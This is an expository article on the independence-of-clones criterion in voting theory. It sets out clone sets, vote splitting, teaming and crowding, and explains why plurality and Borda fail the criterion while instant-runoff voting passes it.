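# Independence of clones and related criteria for comparing single-winner voting methods

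## Ballots, winners and the problem of similar candidates

Independence of clones is a test for voting methods that elect a single winner. If voters treat several candidates as near-duplicates, adding or removing one of them should not change which group of candidates wins. The economist Nicolaus Tideman set out the test in 1987. It belongs to voting theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

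*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) uses the Oregon governor's election of November 1934 to introduce the problem. Joe Dunne had narrowly beaten Peter Zimmerman for the Republican nomination, and Zimmerman then ran as an independent. Charles Martin, the Democrat, won with 116,677 votes, although Zimmerman (95,519) and Dunne (86,923) together took nearly 60% of the vote.

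Dunne and Zimmerman might have split a Republican majority that would have elected either one without the other. That depends on voters' second choices, which Oregon's ballots did not record. If Zimmerman had stayed out and all his supporters had voted for Dunne or Martin instead, Dunne would have needed 62,637 of those votes, about 66%, to win. If Dunne had stayed out, Zimmerman would have needed about 62% of Dunne's supporters.

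Those shares would not be surprising among voters loyal to one party, but Zimmerman's supporters were more mixed. The Oregon Secretary of State lists him as a Republican in the state senate of 1935, and Herzig (1963), in *The Oregon Commonwealth Federation*, places him among the progressive Republicans who fought the private power companies. People saw him as the candidate of the Grange, the state's largest farm organisation. The State Federation of Labor, most of whose rank and file were Democrats, also endorsed him. Martin was a former Republican who campaigned as a supporter of Roosevelt's New Deal. Less than three weeks before the vote, the Heppner Gazette-Times (1934), a local newspaper, called Zimmerman the Progressive candidate and reported that the Republicans were concentrating on a drive to beat him. Without Zimmerman in the race, many of his voters might have gone to Martin, though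 nobody can now tell how many.

### What a ballot records

Oregon used single-choice ballots, on which each voter marks one name. Under plurality voting, the usual method for such ballots, the candidate with the most marks wins, even with well under half of them. On a ranked ballot, the voter puts the candidates in order of preference. On a rated ballot, the voter gives each candidate a separate grade from a fixed scale, such as 0 to 5. Approval voting uses a rated ballot with only two grades, "approve" and "do not approve".

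These ballots carry different amounts of information. One voter might grade Zimmerman 5, Dunne 4 and Martin 0, while another grades them 5, 1 and 0. Both rank the candidates in the same order, but only the first considers Dunne nearly as good as Zimmerman. On a single-choice ballot both would mark Zimmerman, and so would a trade unionist whose second choice was Martin. Which candidates can count as near-duplicates therefore depends on the ballot. Rankings can show that every voter places two candidates next to each other, and ratings can show that every voter grades them alike, but single-choice ballots can show neither.

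Voting theorists call the complete list of ballots cast in an election a profile. For ranked ballots, they usually assume that every voter ranks every candidate, without ties. Holliday and Pacuit (2021) adopt this assumption in *Split Cycle* mostly for convenience, because a single method can have several reasonable versions once voters may tie candidates or leave some out. In a common shorthand, abc is a ballot that ranks a first, b second and c third.

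### From a profile to a winner

A voting method is a rule that assigns a set of one or more winners to every profile. Holliday and Pacuit put no upper limit on the number of voters or candidates in a profile, so plurality voting is the same method whether three people stand or thirty. A method must cover elections with different numbers of candidates for us to ask how adding a candidate affects the result.

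The output is a set because ties are sometimes unavoidable. Two basic conditions make them so:

- Anonymity means that the method treats voters alike: if two voters exchange ballots, the winners stay the same.
- Neutrality means that it treats candidates alike: if two candidates exchange places on every ballot, they also exchange fates.

A chairman's casting vote violates anonymity, and a rule that resolves ties in favour of the older candidate violates neutrality.

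Suppose an election has two voters, one voting ab and the other ba, and a method elects a alone. Exchanging a and b on both ballots must make b the sole winner, by neutrality. But the exchange only swaps which voter cast which ballot, so by anonymity a must still win alone. The same contradiction follows if b wins alone, so a method that satisfies both conditions must declare a tie.

If the final result is a tie, somebody must break it by drawing lots or holding a further vote, and voting theorists generally treat that step as separate from the method. Ties can also occur during a count, for instance when two candidates share last place and the rules call for eliminating one. In such cases, Berker and colleagues count as a winner anyone who wins under at least one way of breaking the tie. Ranked pairs, a method that works from head-to-head results, passes or fails independence of clones depending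 on how it resolves ties of this sort.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Ranked ballots let us simulate a separate election between any two candidates. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x, and x beats y if this margin is positive. For example, in an election with nine voters, four might vote abc, three cba and two bca.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Margin of the first over the second |
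|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| a and c | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| b and c | 6 | 3 | +3 |

Candidate b beats a by 1 and c by 3. A candidate who beats every other candidate head to head is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet. No profile can have two, since each would have to beat the other.

The Condorcet winner here has the fewest first places. Plurality voting elects a, with four first places, although the other five voters all rank a last. Those five split their first places between b and c, three to two. All nine voters rank b and c next to each other. People interpret the Oregon result as following this pattern, with Martin as a.

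Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. The smallest standard example has three voters, whose ballots are abc, bca and cab. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a majority cycle. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a produces the same three ballots, so a method that is both anonymous and neutral must declare a three-way tie.

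Most cycles are less even. Berker and colleagues use one with twelve voters, of whom five vote abc, four vote bca and three vote cab. Here a beats b by 4 votes, b beats c by 6, and c beats a by only 2. Because the cycle is not symmetric, a method can choose a single winner while still treating the candidates equally. For example, it could ignore the narrowest of the three wins, which leaves a unbeaten. The cycle would also disappear if two of the four bca voters put a above c, because a would then beat both rivals and be the Condorcet winner.

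The Smith set extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to profiles that lack one. It is the smallest group of candidates who each beat every candidate outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains that candidate alone. In the cycles above, it contains a, b and c. If a fourth candidate, d, joins and every voter ranks d last, the Smith set is still a, b and c, because each of them beats d. If two candidates tie head to head, the Smith set contains both or neither, since neither beats the other.

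Every profile has exactly one Smith set. The full set of candidates always qualifies, because there is nobody outside it to beat. If two groups qualified and neither contained the other, some candidate x would belong only to the first and some candidate y only to the second, so x and y would each have to beat the other, which is impossible. The qualifying groups are therefore nested, and one of them is the smallest.

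### What it means to pass or fail a criterion

A voting criterion is a condition that a method must meet on every possible profile. Condorcet consistency requires that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the method elects that candidate and nobody else. Monotonicity requires that a winner never becomes a loser because some voters rank that candidate higher while keeping the others in the same order.

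Proving that a method satisfies a criterion requires an argument that covers all profiles, but a single counterexample shows that it fails, however many other profiles it handles correctly. The nine-voter profile above shows that two widely used methods are not Condorcet consistent. Plurality voting elects a. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, removes b first and passes b's two ballots to c, who then defeats a by five votes to four. Neither method elects b, the Condorcet winner.

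A method also fails a criterion whether it violates it on one profile in a million or on half of them, so a failure doesn't show how often violations occur. Estimating that requires examining real ballots or running simulations that assume some distribution of voters' preferences.

Holliday and Pacuit give several reasons to care about a failure that may almost never happen. First, people are often highly uncertain which profiles are likely, so they cannot be confident that a failure is rare. Second, improbable things happen. Many had thought instant-runoff voting was unlikely to pass over a Condorcet winner, but it did so in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The city later repealed the method. Third, they argue, a failure may be a sign that a method handles votes in a fundamentally wrong way. The argument from uncertainty is limited, because not knowing how common a failure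 is gives no ground for thinking it common. It is more persuasive for a method meant for general use than for one used by a club that knows its members and rarely has more than three candidates. The third reason does not depend on frequency, but it will not persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with the behaviour that the criterion rules out.

A method can pass independence of clones and still be useless for choosing a winner. For example, a method that declares all the candidates tied for the win, whatever the ballots, is anonymous, neutral and monotone. It also passes independence of clones, because removing a near-duplicate leaves everybody else a winner as before. Passing one criterion is therefore weak evidence in favour of a method, and theorists look at several together. They often have to trade one against another. In Holliday and Pacuit's comparison of methods, plurality voting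 is monotone but fails independence of clones, and the reverse is true of instant-runoff voting.

Criteria also differ in what they compare. Condorcet consistency concerns a single profile. Monotonicity concerns two profiles with the same candidates, before and after some voters raise one of them. Independence of clones compares the results before and after removing a candidate from every ballot. The voters' order among the remaining candidates stays fixed, so the test isolates the effect of the method from any change of mind during a campaign. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is far more demanding. It requires the outcome between two candidates to be independent of every third one, whereas independence of clones applies only where voters have placed candidates together on their ballots.

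## What a clone is and what independence of clones requires

When Nicolaus Tideman was twelve, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. As he recalls in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), he made a quick calculation and nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11, so he became treasurer.

The children voted for one name each, so nobody knows their second choices. To turn the story into a test case, Tideman supposes that all of Michelle's voters ranked Charlotte second and all of Charlotte's voters ranked Michelle second:

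| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 13 | Tideman first, then the two girls in either order |
| 12 | Michelle, Charlotte, Tideman |
| 11 | Charlotte, Michelle, Tideman |

On these ballots, either Michelle or Charlotte would have beaten him by 23 votes to 13 if the other had not stood.

### When candidates count as clones

A clone set is a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, whom every voter ranks together, with no outside candidate between two members or tied with one. Voters may disagree about the order inside the group, as Michelle's and Charlotte's supporters do.

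With three candidates, a voter can separate two of them only by ranking the third in between. The 13 children who ranked Tideman first therefore could not separate the girls. If even one supporter of Michelle had ranked Tideman second, the girls would not have been clones. Their friendship is irrelevant because the definition refers only to ballots.

A clone set must contain at least two candidates but not all of them. The full set of candidates would always qualify, since there is no outsider to come between them, so counting it as a clone set would tell us nothing. A single candidate is excluded because the test is to remove one member of the set and check whether one of the others still wins, and nobody would be left. Two-candidate elections therefore contain no clone sets.

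Tideman chose this definition because adjacency on every ballot suggests that voters see the clones as extremely close together. If all voters place the candidates in one shared space, for instance on a line from left to right, and prefer whoever is nearest to them, no voter can rank a third candidate between two who stand at the same point.

The inference does not run the other way, as Zavist and Tideman (1989) acknowledge in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*. Candidates who are some distance apart can form a clone set simply because no voter happens to hold the preferences that would separate them. Suppose a stands at 0 on a line, b at 4 and c at 10. The ballots then depend on where the voters stand:

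| Voter's position | Ballot |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | abc |
| Between 2 and 5 | bac |
| Between 5 and 7 | bca |
| Above 7 | cba |

Only the ballot bca separates a from b, so a and b are clones if no voter stands between 5 and 7, even though the two candidates are 4 units apart. If no voter stands between 2 and 5 either, the electorate is polarised and only the ballots abc and cba remain. Then b forms one clone set with a and another with c, although a and c are at opposite ends of the line. Two extremists from opposite ends can also be clones of each other if every voter ranks both below all the other candidates.

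The definition identifies candidates whom these particular voters never separate by ranking another candidate between them. Such candidates need not be alike, but a method that counts only rankings has no better evidence of similarity. On rated ballots, where a voter can grade two candidates equally, clones can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

### The two conditions

Independence of clones consists of two conditions on what happens when one member of a clone set leaves every ballot.

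- The group condition: some member of the clone set wins if and only if some remaining member wins after the removal.
- The outsider condition: a candidate outside the clone set wins if and only if that candidate also wins after the removal.

Tideman's original wording of the group condition leaves some doubt about whether one clone or every clone must win. Zavist and Tideman settled this by restating both conditions in terms of sets. Here V(s) is the set of winners in profile s, C is a clone set, x is a member of C, and s − x is the profile with x removed. The group condition requires that V(s) contains a member of C exactly when V(s − x) does. The outsider condition requires that every candidate y outside C belongs to V(s) exactly when y belongs to V(s − x). A method is independent of clones if both conditions hold for every profile, every clone set in it and every member of that set.

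In the school election, plurality voting violates both conditions. Tideman, the outsider, wins when all three candidates are on the ballot, but Michelle wins once Charlotte is removed. The removal changes whether one of the girls wins, which violates the group condition, and whether Tideman wins, which violates the outsider condition.

The conditions alone do not rule out his victory. A perverse method that elected him with 13 votes against Michelle's 23 could also elect him when Charlotte stood, and it would satisfy the conditions on these ballots. Any method that follows majority rule between two candidates elects Michelle when Charlotte does not stand, so if it is also independent of clones, it must elect one of the girls when all three stand.

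For a method that always elects exactly one candidate, the outsider condition is sufficient. If a clone wins before the removal, no outsider does, so no outsider can win afterward and a remaining clone must. If ties are possible, both conditions are necessary. Suppose an outsider *a* ties for the win with one of two clones, and removing the other clone leaves *a* as the sole winner. The same outsiders win before and after the removal, but no clone wins afterward.

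Clones can also be removed one after another. Taking one away from a set of five leaves a clone set of four, and so on until one member remains. The group condition therefore guarantees that a group of any size wins exactly when a single remaining member would win. It doesn't matter which member remains, because every voter ranks all of them in the same position relative to the candidates outside the group.

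The conditions do not determine which clone wins. If a method elects Michelle when both girls stand, it may elect Charlotte when both girls and a third friend stand. It may even elect a clone whom every voter ranks below another clone. Zavist and Tideman justify the requirement in terms of locations, arguing that the number of candidates at each point in the voters' shared space should not affect which point wins. The stronger requirement of composition consistency addresses the choice among candidates at the same point.

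### Three ways to fail

A method can break the conditions in three directions, which have the names vote splitting, teaming and crowding. Electowiki's *Independence of clone alternatives*, an article in a wiki on voting methods, defines them by what happens when one candidate gains a clone:

| Failure | Effect of adding the clone | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|
| Vote splitting | The win moves from the cloned group to an outsider | Both |
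| Teaming | The win moves from an outsider to the cloned group | Both |
| Crowding | The win moves from one outsider to another | Outsider condition only |

The school election is a case of vote splitting, in which Michelle lost because Charlotte entered. Under a method prone to teaming, Tideman's best move would have been to nominate a friend of his own. Crowding is harder to exploit, since whoever adds the clone has to know which outsider will benefit. The group condition is not enough by itself to rule out crowding, because the cloned group loses both before and after the clone is added.

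A single method can have several of these failures. Electowiki gives examples of both crowding and teaming for Copeland's method, which compares candidates by their number of head-to-head wins. The table assumes a single winner before and after a clone is added. Ties allow intermediate cases, such as a clone turning an outright win into a shared one.

### Nested, overlapping and larger clone sets

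A profile can contain several clone sets at once. If two voters cast the ballots abcd and dcab, there are three clone sets: {a, b}, {c, d} and {a, b, c}. Both voters rank the members of each set consecutively. The set {a, b} lies inside {a, b, c}, while {c, d} overlaps {a, b, c} at c.

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011), in *Clone Structures in Voters' Preferences*, worked out which combinations of clone sets are possible. When two clone sets overlap, the candidates they share stay together on every ballot, and so do all the candidates in the two sets combined. The candidates left in each set after removing the shared ones also stay together. In the example, this means no voter can rank c between a and b. Since d is outside the clone set {a, b, c}, such a voter would have to rank d above or below all three, which would put a or b between the clones c and d.

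Elkind and colleagues also count each single candidate and the full set of candidates as clone sets. Under this definition, an election with m candidates has at most m(m + 1)/2 clone sets. With four candidates the limit is ten, of which five are clone sets in Tideman's sense. An election reaches the limit when all voters submit the same ranking, because every group of consecutive candidates in that ranking is then a clone set. The three-voter cycle abc, bca, cab has no clone sets in Tideman's sense, because each pair is separated on one of the ballots.

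Because clone sets can overlap, the ballots may not show which candidate is a clone of which. Electowiki gives the example of two voters, one ranking the candidates abc and the other cba. If a and c were the original candidates, b may have entered as a clone of either. A method must satisfy the conditions in both cases, because they apply to every clone set regardless of the order in which the candidates entered.

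If we treat b and c as the clones and remove c, the ballots become ab and ba, and any anonymous and neutral method declares a tie. Since a is outside the clone set and is among the winners of this reduced election, independence of clones requires a to be among the winners of the full election too. The same argument with a and b as the clones shows that c must also be among the winners. An anonymous and neutral method that satisfies independence of clones may therefore include b among the winners but cannot elect b alone, even if b seems the natural compromise between the two opposed voters.

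Clone sets of three or more also need separate treatment, because a test on pairs does not cover them. Suppose voters always rank w, x and y in one block, but in the order wxy on some ballots, xyw on others and ywx on the rest. The three form a clone set, but no two of them do, because the third member separates each pair on some ballot.

Tideman found methods for which the number of clones matters. One is minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. If a candidate gains one clone, at least one of the two does not lose to the other, so its worst defeat is the same as the original candidate's was. But three clones can beat one another in a cycle, so that each loses to another clone. In Tideman's example with 27 voters, the outsider z loses to each of three clones by only 3 votes, while the clones beat one another by 5, 9 and 13, so minimax elects z. If the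 clone w is removed, the clone x beats both remaining candidates and wins.

Some later definitions cover only pairs of clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) states the two conditions for a pair, for simplicity, and notes that the original definition allows sets of any size. Minimax fails the original criterion but would pass the pair version, so the restriction can change which methods count as independent of clones.

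### Candidates who look alike head to head

Clones have identical head-to-head records against candidates outside the clone set. Each voter ranks an outside candidate either above all the clones or below all of them, so that candidate has the same margin against every clone.

Two candidates can have identical pairwise records against every other candidate without being clones. Suppose one voter submits acb and another bca. Candidates a and b each tie with c, but they are not clones by Tideman's definition because c is ranked between them on both ballots. They are not clones under the spatial interpretation either, since neither voter treats them as close.

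Some methods cannot distinguish the two situations. In the profile with acb and bca, every margin is zero. The same is true of the profile with abc and cba, in which a and b are clones. A method that uses only margins must therefore produce the same winners in both.

Camps, Mora and Saumell (2009) prove in *A Continuous Rating Method for Preferential Voting. The Complete Case* that the ranking produced by the Schulze method, a way of resolving majority cycles, is independent of clones. Their proof assumes only that the members of a group have the same head-to-head scores against each outsider, so it covers all clone sets and also many groups that voters do not rank together. This is more than Tideman's conditions require, but it is not obviously an advantage, because the reason for the conditions was that clones might be near one another.

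### Florida in 2000

The best-known modern example of a spoiled election, the 2000 presidential election in Florida, meets the definition of clones only with additional assumptions. Under plurality voting, George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency.

Holliday and Pacuit imagine ranked ballots for this election. Bush's voters all rank Gore second and Nader third, Gore's voters all rank Nader second, and Nader's voters all rank Gore second. This makes Gore and Nader clones. Without Nader, Gore wins by about 97,000 votes, so plurality voting violates the outsider condition with respect to Bush.

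They add that real ballots would not have looked like this, because some voters would surely have put Bush between the other two. A moderate Democrat might have ranked Gore first, Bush second and Nader last. One such ballot among the 5.9 million would have meant that Gore and Nader were not clones, so the criterion would not have restricted the result.

Spoiling the election required much less agreement. If all of Nader's voters had chosen between Gore and Bush, Gore would have needed 49,013 of them to win, or 50.3%. A definition that requires unanimity among millions of people leaves out cases in which a bare majority of a small party's supporters would have changed the outcome. Delemazure points out that exact clones are unlikely in any large political election, since some voters always have unusual preferences. The criterion's practical value depends on whether methods that pass it also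 work well with approximate clones.

### Ties on ballots and ties for the win

When voters may rank candidates equally, clones can tie with one another, because a voter who ranks Michelle and Charlotte equal has not separated them. Under Tideman's definition, however, a group of candidates is not a clone set if even one ballot ranks an outsider equal to any of them.

Camps and colleagues use a more permissive definition. They require each voter to rank every outsider above all members of the group, below them all or tied with them all. More groups then count as clone sets, so the criterion becomes harder to satisfy. For example, suppose a method divides a vote equally among the candidates a voter ranks joint first. A voter who ranks a and b joint first gives each of them half a vote. If b gains a clone and the voter ranks all three joint first, a receives only a third of a vote and could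 lose the election as a result. That would violate the criterion under the permissive definition but not under Tideman's.

Camps and colleagues also set conditions on the collective ranking of all the candidates, whereas Tideman's conditions concern only the winners. The clones must stay together in that ranking, and replacing them with one candidate must leave the rest of it unchanged.

Ties for the win raise a different problem, because the two conditions apply to the set of winners, and an equal lottery among those winners can still favor the side that nominated more clones. Had the 36 children in the school election divided evenly, with 18 ranking Tideman first and 18 ranking Michelle first, Charlotte second and him third, a method could have declared all three tied without breaking either condition. If the class then drew one of the three names at random, Tideman's chance of winning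 would be one in three. It would be one in two without Charlotte, and one in eleven with ten girls in the tie.

Tideman's remedy is to draw a ballot instead of a name and elect whichever of the tied candidates that ballot ranks highest. In the example, 18 of the 36 ballots rank Tideman above every girl and 18 rank him below them all, so his chance is one half whether he faces one girl or ten. This works for any set of clones because each ballot ranks every outsider either above the whole set or below it, so the number of clones in the tie can't change whether the drawn ballot selects a clone or an outsider.

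If the drawn ballot has a tie at the top, a further lottery settles it. Under the strict definition, no voter ties a clone with an outsider, so this lottery never decides between the group and another candidate. Using the chairman's ballot every time would neutralise cloning just as well, but it would violate anonymity. A random draw satisfies anonymity because it gives every voter the same chance of deciding.

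Electowiki's definition accounts for random tie-breaking by requiring that deleting a clone not change the chance of winning for any candidate outside the clone set. A method that breaks ties by picking among the tied candidates with equal probability can fail this requirement even when its set of winners satisfies both of Tideman's conditions.

Ties that arise during the count can also make a method fail independence of clones. Tideman introduced ranked pairs in the same paper, but he proved it independent of clones only for profiles without certain equal margins. He found no counterexample among the remaining profiles and invited others to look for one. Two years later Zavist and Tideman published a counterexample with seven candidates and nine voters, in which one candidate can win when a clone of another candidate is on the ballot but not when that clone is removed. They repaired the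 method by using one voter's ranking to decide how to treat equal margins.

### Where the definition came from

Tideman points out that people had long known instant-runoff voting avoids some vote splitting. In the 1980s, several people separately arrived at a new definition that could be used to test any voting method.

In a 1984 paper, A. Chaudhuri and D. Roy defined a "party or ideological group" exactly as Tideman defines a clone set. They proposed two "nonproliferation criteria" that correspond to his conditions. According to Tideman, they were developing their paper at the same time as he was developing his, and they stated some of the same results about particular methods without proving them.

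Thomas Zavist reached part of the idea in *Toward Consensus* (1986), a paper mainly about approval voting among people who know one another's preferences. His "adjacent candidates" are pairs of clones, and his "adjacency preservation" is independence of clones for such pairs. The paper also contains a procedure equivalent to ranked pairs. He and Tideman then wrote the 1989 paper. Camps and colleagues therefore credit the requirement to both men and date it to 1986–87, but they leave out Chaudhuri and Roy.

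Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier studied the same kind of group in 1996, starting from a different problem. According to Elkind and colleagues, they considered people choosing among several projects, each with several variants. Voters are likely to rank the variants of one project next to each other, as they might with two designs for the same bridge, even if nobody added a variant to manipulate the vote. They also asked which variant of the winning project a method should select, which Tideman's two conditions do not determine.

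## Plurality, Borda and instant-runoff voting

Plurality voting counts only each voter's first choice, while the Borda count awards points based on each candidate's position on the ballot. Instant-runoff voting counts first choices initially and uses lower choices only as candidates are eliminated. Of the three, only instant-runoff voting is independent of clones.

### Plurality and the twelve-voter profile

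Berker and colleagues compare plurality and instant-runoff voting on a single profile. It is the twelve-voter cycle from earlier, with candidate a replaced by two clones, a1 and a2:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

Plurality elects b, who has four first places. Candidates a1 and c have three each, and a2 has two. If a2 leaves, the two ballots that had a2 on top count for a1, who now wins with five first places to b's four and c's three. As in the school election, plurality violates both conditions.

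Under plurality, adding a clone can only hurt its own side. The clone takes first places only from the candidate it resembles, so every other candidate's total stays the same. Teaming is impossible because no clone can end up with more first places than the original had alone. Crowding is also impossible because the order among the other candidates does not change.

### How clones help under Borda

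The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, scores candidates by their position on each ballot. With m candidates, a first place is worth m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to zero for last place. The candidate with the most points wins.

Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, shows the effect of a clone with five voters. Two rank x above y and three rank y above x, so y wins by three points to two. Now a clone x' enters, and every voter ranks it just below x:

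| Voters | Ballot | Points for x | Points for x' | Points for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x, x', y | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | y, x, x' | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Candidate x now wins by seven points to six, although no voter has changed how they rank x against y. A candidate's Borda score is the number of times voters rank that candidate above another. All five voters rank x above x', which gives x five more points, but only three rank y above x', so y gains three.

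More clones make the effect stronger. Suppose k of n voters prefer x to y, and t clones enter, all just below x on every ballot. Then x has k + tn points and y has (t + 1)(n − k), so x wins if k is greater than n/(t + 2). x needs more than half the voters without clones, more than a third with one clone, and more than a tenth with eight.

The trick depends on voters agreeing that the clone is worse than the original. If y's three supporters had ranked x' above x, y would have won with six points to five for x' and four for x. If y's supporters also nominate a clone, whom everyone ranks just below y, then y leads x again by eleven points to nine. Borda therefore gives both sides a reason to nominate weaker versions of their own candidate.

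Clones can also cause crowding under Borda. Tideman tests many methods on a profile with 48 voters and two pairs of clones, v with w and y with z:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 9 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 8 | w, v, x, z, y |
| 15 | x, z, y, w, v |
| 16 | y, z, v, w, x |

With all five candidates, y wins with 103 points and x has 94. If w leaves, x wins with 79 points and y has 72. Neither x nor y is a clone of w, but which of them wins depends on whether w runs. Because 31 voters rank y above w and only 15 rank x above w, y gains 16 points on x when w runs.

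### Why every points system fails

Plurality and Borda are positional scoring rules, which give points for each position on a ballot and elect the candidate with the highest total. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for the rest. Veto, another such rule, takes away a point for last place, so the candidate with the fewest last places wins. Berker and colleagues note that clones help each other under veto by splitting last places among themselves.

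Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014) report in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* that the only scoring rule independent of clones is the trivial one, which gives equal points for every position, so all candidates always tie.

Freeman and colleagues prove this in the full version of their paper. They first show that all positions between first and last must earn the same points, because a clone pushes some outsiders down a place and leaves others where they were. For example, if two voters cast the ballots acbd and bdac, candidates c and d each have one second place and one fourth place, so they have the same score under any points system. When a gains a clone a', the ballots become a, a', c, b, d and b, d, a, a', c. Candidate c now has a third and a fifth place, while d has a second and a fifth, so they no longer tie if second and third place earn different points.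 Additional ballots can put both far ahead of everyone else without favouring either, and the clone's entry then decides which of these two outsiders wins.

This argument excludes Borda. The remaining rules can give nonzero points only for first and last place. To test them, Freeman and colleagues use a profile in which every candidate holds every position equally often, so all of them tie. They then split one candidate into two clones, each ranked above the other equally often. Each clone has half as many first places and half as many last places as any other candidate. The clones' scores therefore differ from the other candidates' scores, which breaks the tie and excludes both plurality and veto.

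The remaining possibility is a rule whose points for first and last place cancel out, such as +1 and −1. Suppose a and b each have two first places, and other candidates fill the bottom of every ballot. If a gains a clone and the two clones take one first place each, b wins alone. The reverse rule, which rewards last places and penalises first places, fails in the same way when clones split last places. A rule that gives equal points for some numbers of candidates and unequal points for others also fails, because adding one clone can switch the election from one kind of scoring to the other.

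### A clone condition that plurality passes

Goto shows that plurality passes a restricted test in which every voter ranks the clone immediately below the original. The clone gets no first places, so the plurality result stays the same. Goto proves that plurality is the only method that meets this condition together with anonymity, neutrality and consistency. Consistency means that if two separate groups of voters would elect some of the same candidates, the combined electorate elects exactly those shared candidates. Borda satisfies the other three conditions but fails this one, as the five-voter example shows.

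Despite this result, plurality is still open to the usual complaint about vote splitting. A candidate whom every voter considers worse than a close rival does not split the vote, whereas Charlotte could spoil the school election because eleven children preferred her to Michelle.

Goto also considers clones that some voters prefer to the original. Among voters with the same ranking of the original candidates, a fixed share p puts the original above the clone. Adding the clone must not change which original candidates win. When p lies strictly between 0 and 1, a few non-trivial scoring rules meet this requirement in elections with up to three candidates. For instance, Borda's points of 2, 1 and 0 work if p is one half. With four or more candidates, only the trivial rule works, even if the designer of the rule knows p in advance.

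### Instant-runoff voting, round by round

Instant-runoff voting counts each ballot for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on each. The last candidate left wins. Officials usually stop once a candidate has a majority of the votes still in the count, which does not affect the result because that candidate can never have the fewest votes in a later round.

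Instant-runoff voting is essentially the only ranking-based method that has been used to elect political officeholders, according to Delemazure and Peters (2024) in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*. Australia has elected its House of Representatives this way since 1918, and Ireland uses the method to choose its president. Maine and Alaska use it for several offices. Alaskans voted to keep it in November 2026, with about 53.5% against repeal in an unofficial count reported by Percival (2026) in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*.

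On the twelve-voter profile, the count takes three rounds:

| Round | a1 | a2 | b | c | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | a2, whose two ballots pass to a1 |
| 2 | 5 | – | 4 | 3 | c, whose three ballots pass to a1 |
| 3 | 8 | – | 4 | – | b |

Candidate a1 wins by eight votes to four. If a2 had not stood, the count would have started at the second round of this table, with five votes for a1, four for b and three for c, and continued in the same way. If a1 had not stood instead, a2 would have had those five votes and won. With both on the ballot, the method elects a1 although nine of the twelve voters prefer a2, but independence of clones does not cover the choice between them.

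### Why instant-runoff voting passes

Tideman proved that the same thing happens with any clone set on any profile. His argument, given here for the case without ties, compares a count that includes several clones with a count that includes only one of them.

1. Every voter ranks the clones in one block. As long as at least one clone remains, a ballot counts for a clone exactly when no remaining outsider ranks above the block. The clones' combined total, and the total of each outsider, therefore depend on which outsiders remain and not on how many clones do.
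2. If a clone drops out while another remains, all its ballots pass to other clones, because no voter ranks an outsider in between. No outsider gains or loses a vote.
3. If an outsider drops out while several clones remain, that outsider has fewer votes than anyone else, including each clone. In the count with a single clone, that clone would hold all the clones' votes combined, so the same outsider would still be in last place and would drop out next.
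4. At some point, either only one clone remains or all the outsiders have gone. In the first case, the remaining clone has exactly the votes that a single clone would have had, and it occupies the same position relative to the outsiders on every ballot. The two counts are identical from then on. In the second case, a clone wins both counts.

Outsiders therefore drop out in the same order however many clones run, and the last remaining clone outlasts the same outsiders. Removing one clone doesn't change the winner if an outsider was winning, and if a clone was winning, one of the remaining clones still wins.

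The second step requires voters to rank the other clones. A ballot that ranks only a1 stops counting when a1 is eliminated, even if a2 is still in the race. Such ballots do not contradict the theorem, because a voter who leaves everyone else blank ties a2 with the outsiders, so a1 and a2 are not clones under Tideman's definition. Voters cannot always rank every clone, because some elections limit how many candidates they may rank. In Minneapolis the limit is three, so a voter who supports a group of four clones must leave one out.

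### Ties for last place

When two candidates tie for the fewest votes, the method needs an additional rule, and some rules undo the protection against clones. One possibility is to eliminate all the tied candidates together. Suppose twelve voters cast these ballots:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 3 | b, a1, a2, c |
| 5 | c, b, a1, a2 |

The clones tie for last place with two votes each. If both drop out at once, their four ballots pass to b, who beats c by seven votes to five. But if a2 had not stood, a1 would have had four votes, b would have dropped out with three, and a1 would have beaten c by seven to five. If only one of the tied clones drops out, its two votes pass to the other, who then has four and wins in the same way.

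Officials normally settle such a tie when it arises. Tideman instead recommends the convention described earlier, in which every candidate who wins under at least one way of breaking the tie counts as a winner. This makes the method independent of clones on all profiles, even those with ties. He acknowledges that the convention would be impractical without a computer.

### Why elimination alone is not enough

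Other methods also eliminate candidates and transfer support, but they are not independent of clones if they eliminate too many candidates at once or score them differently from instant-runoff voting.

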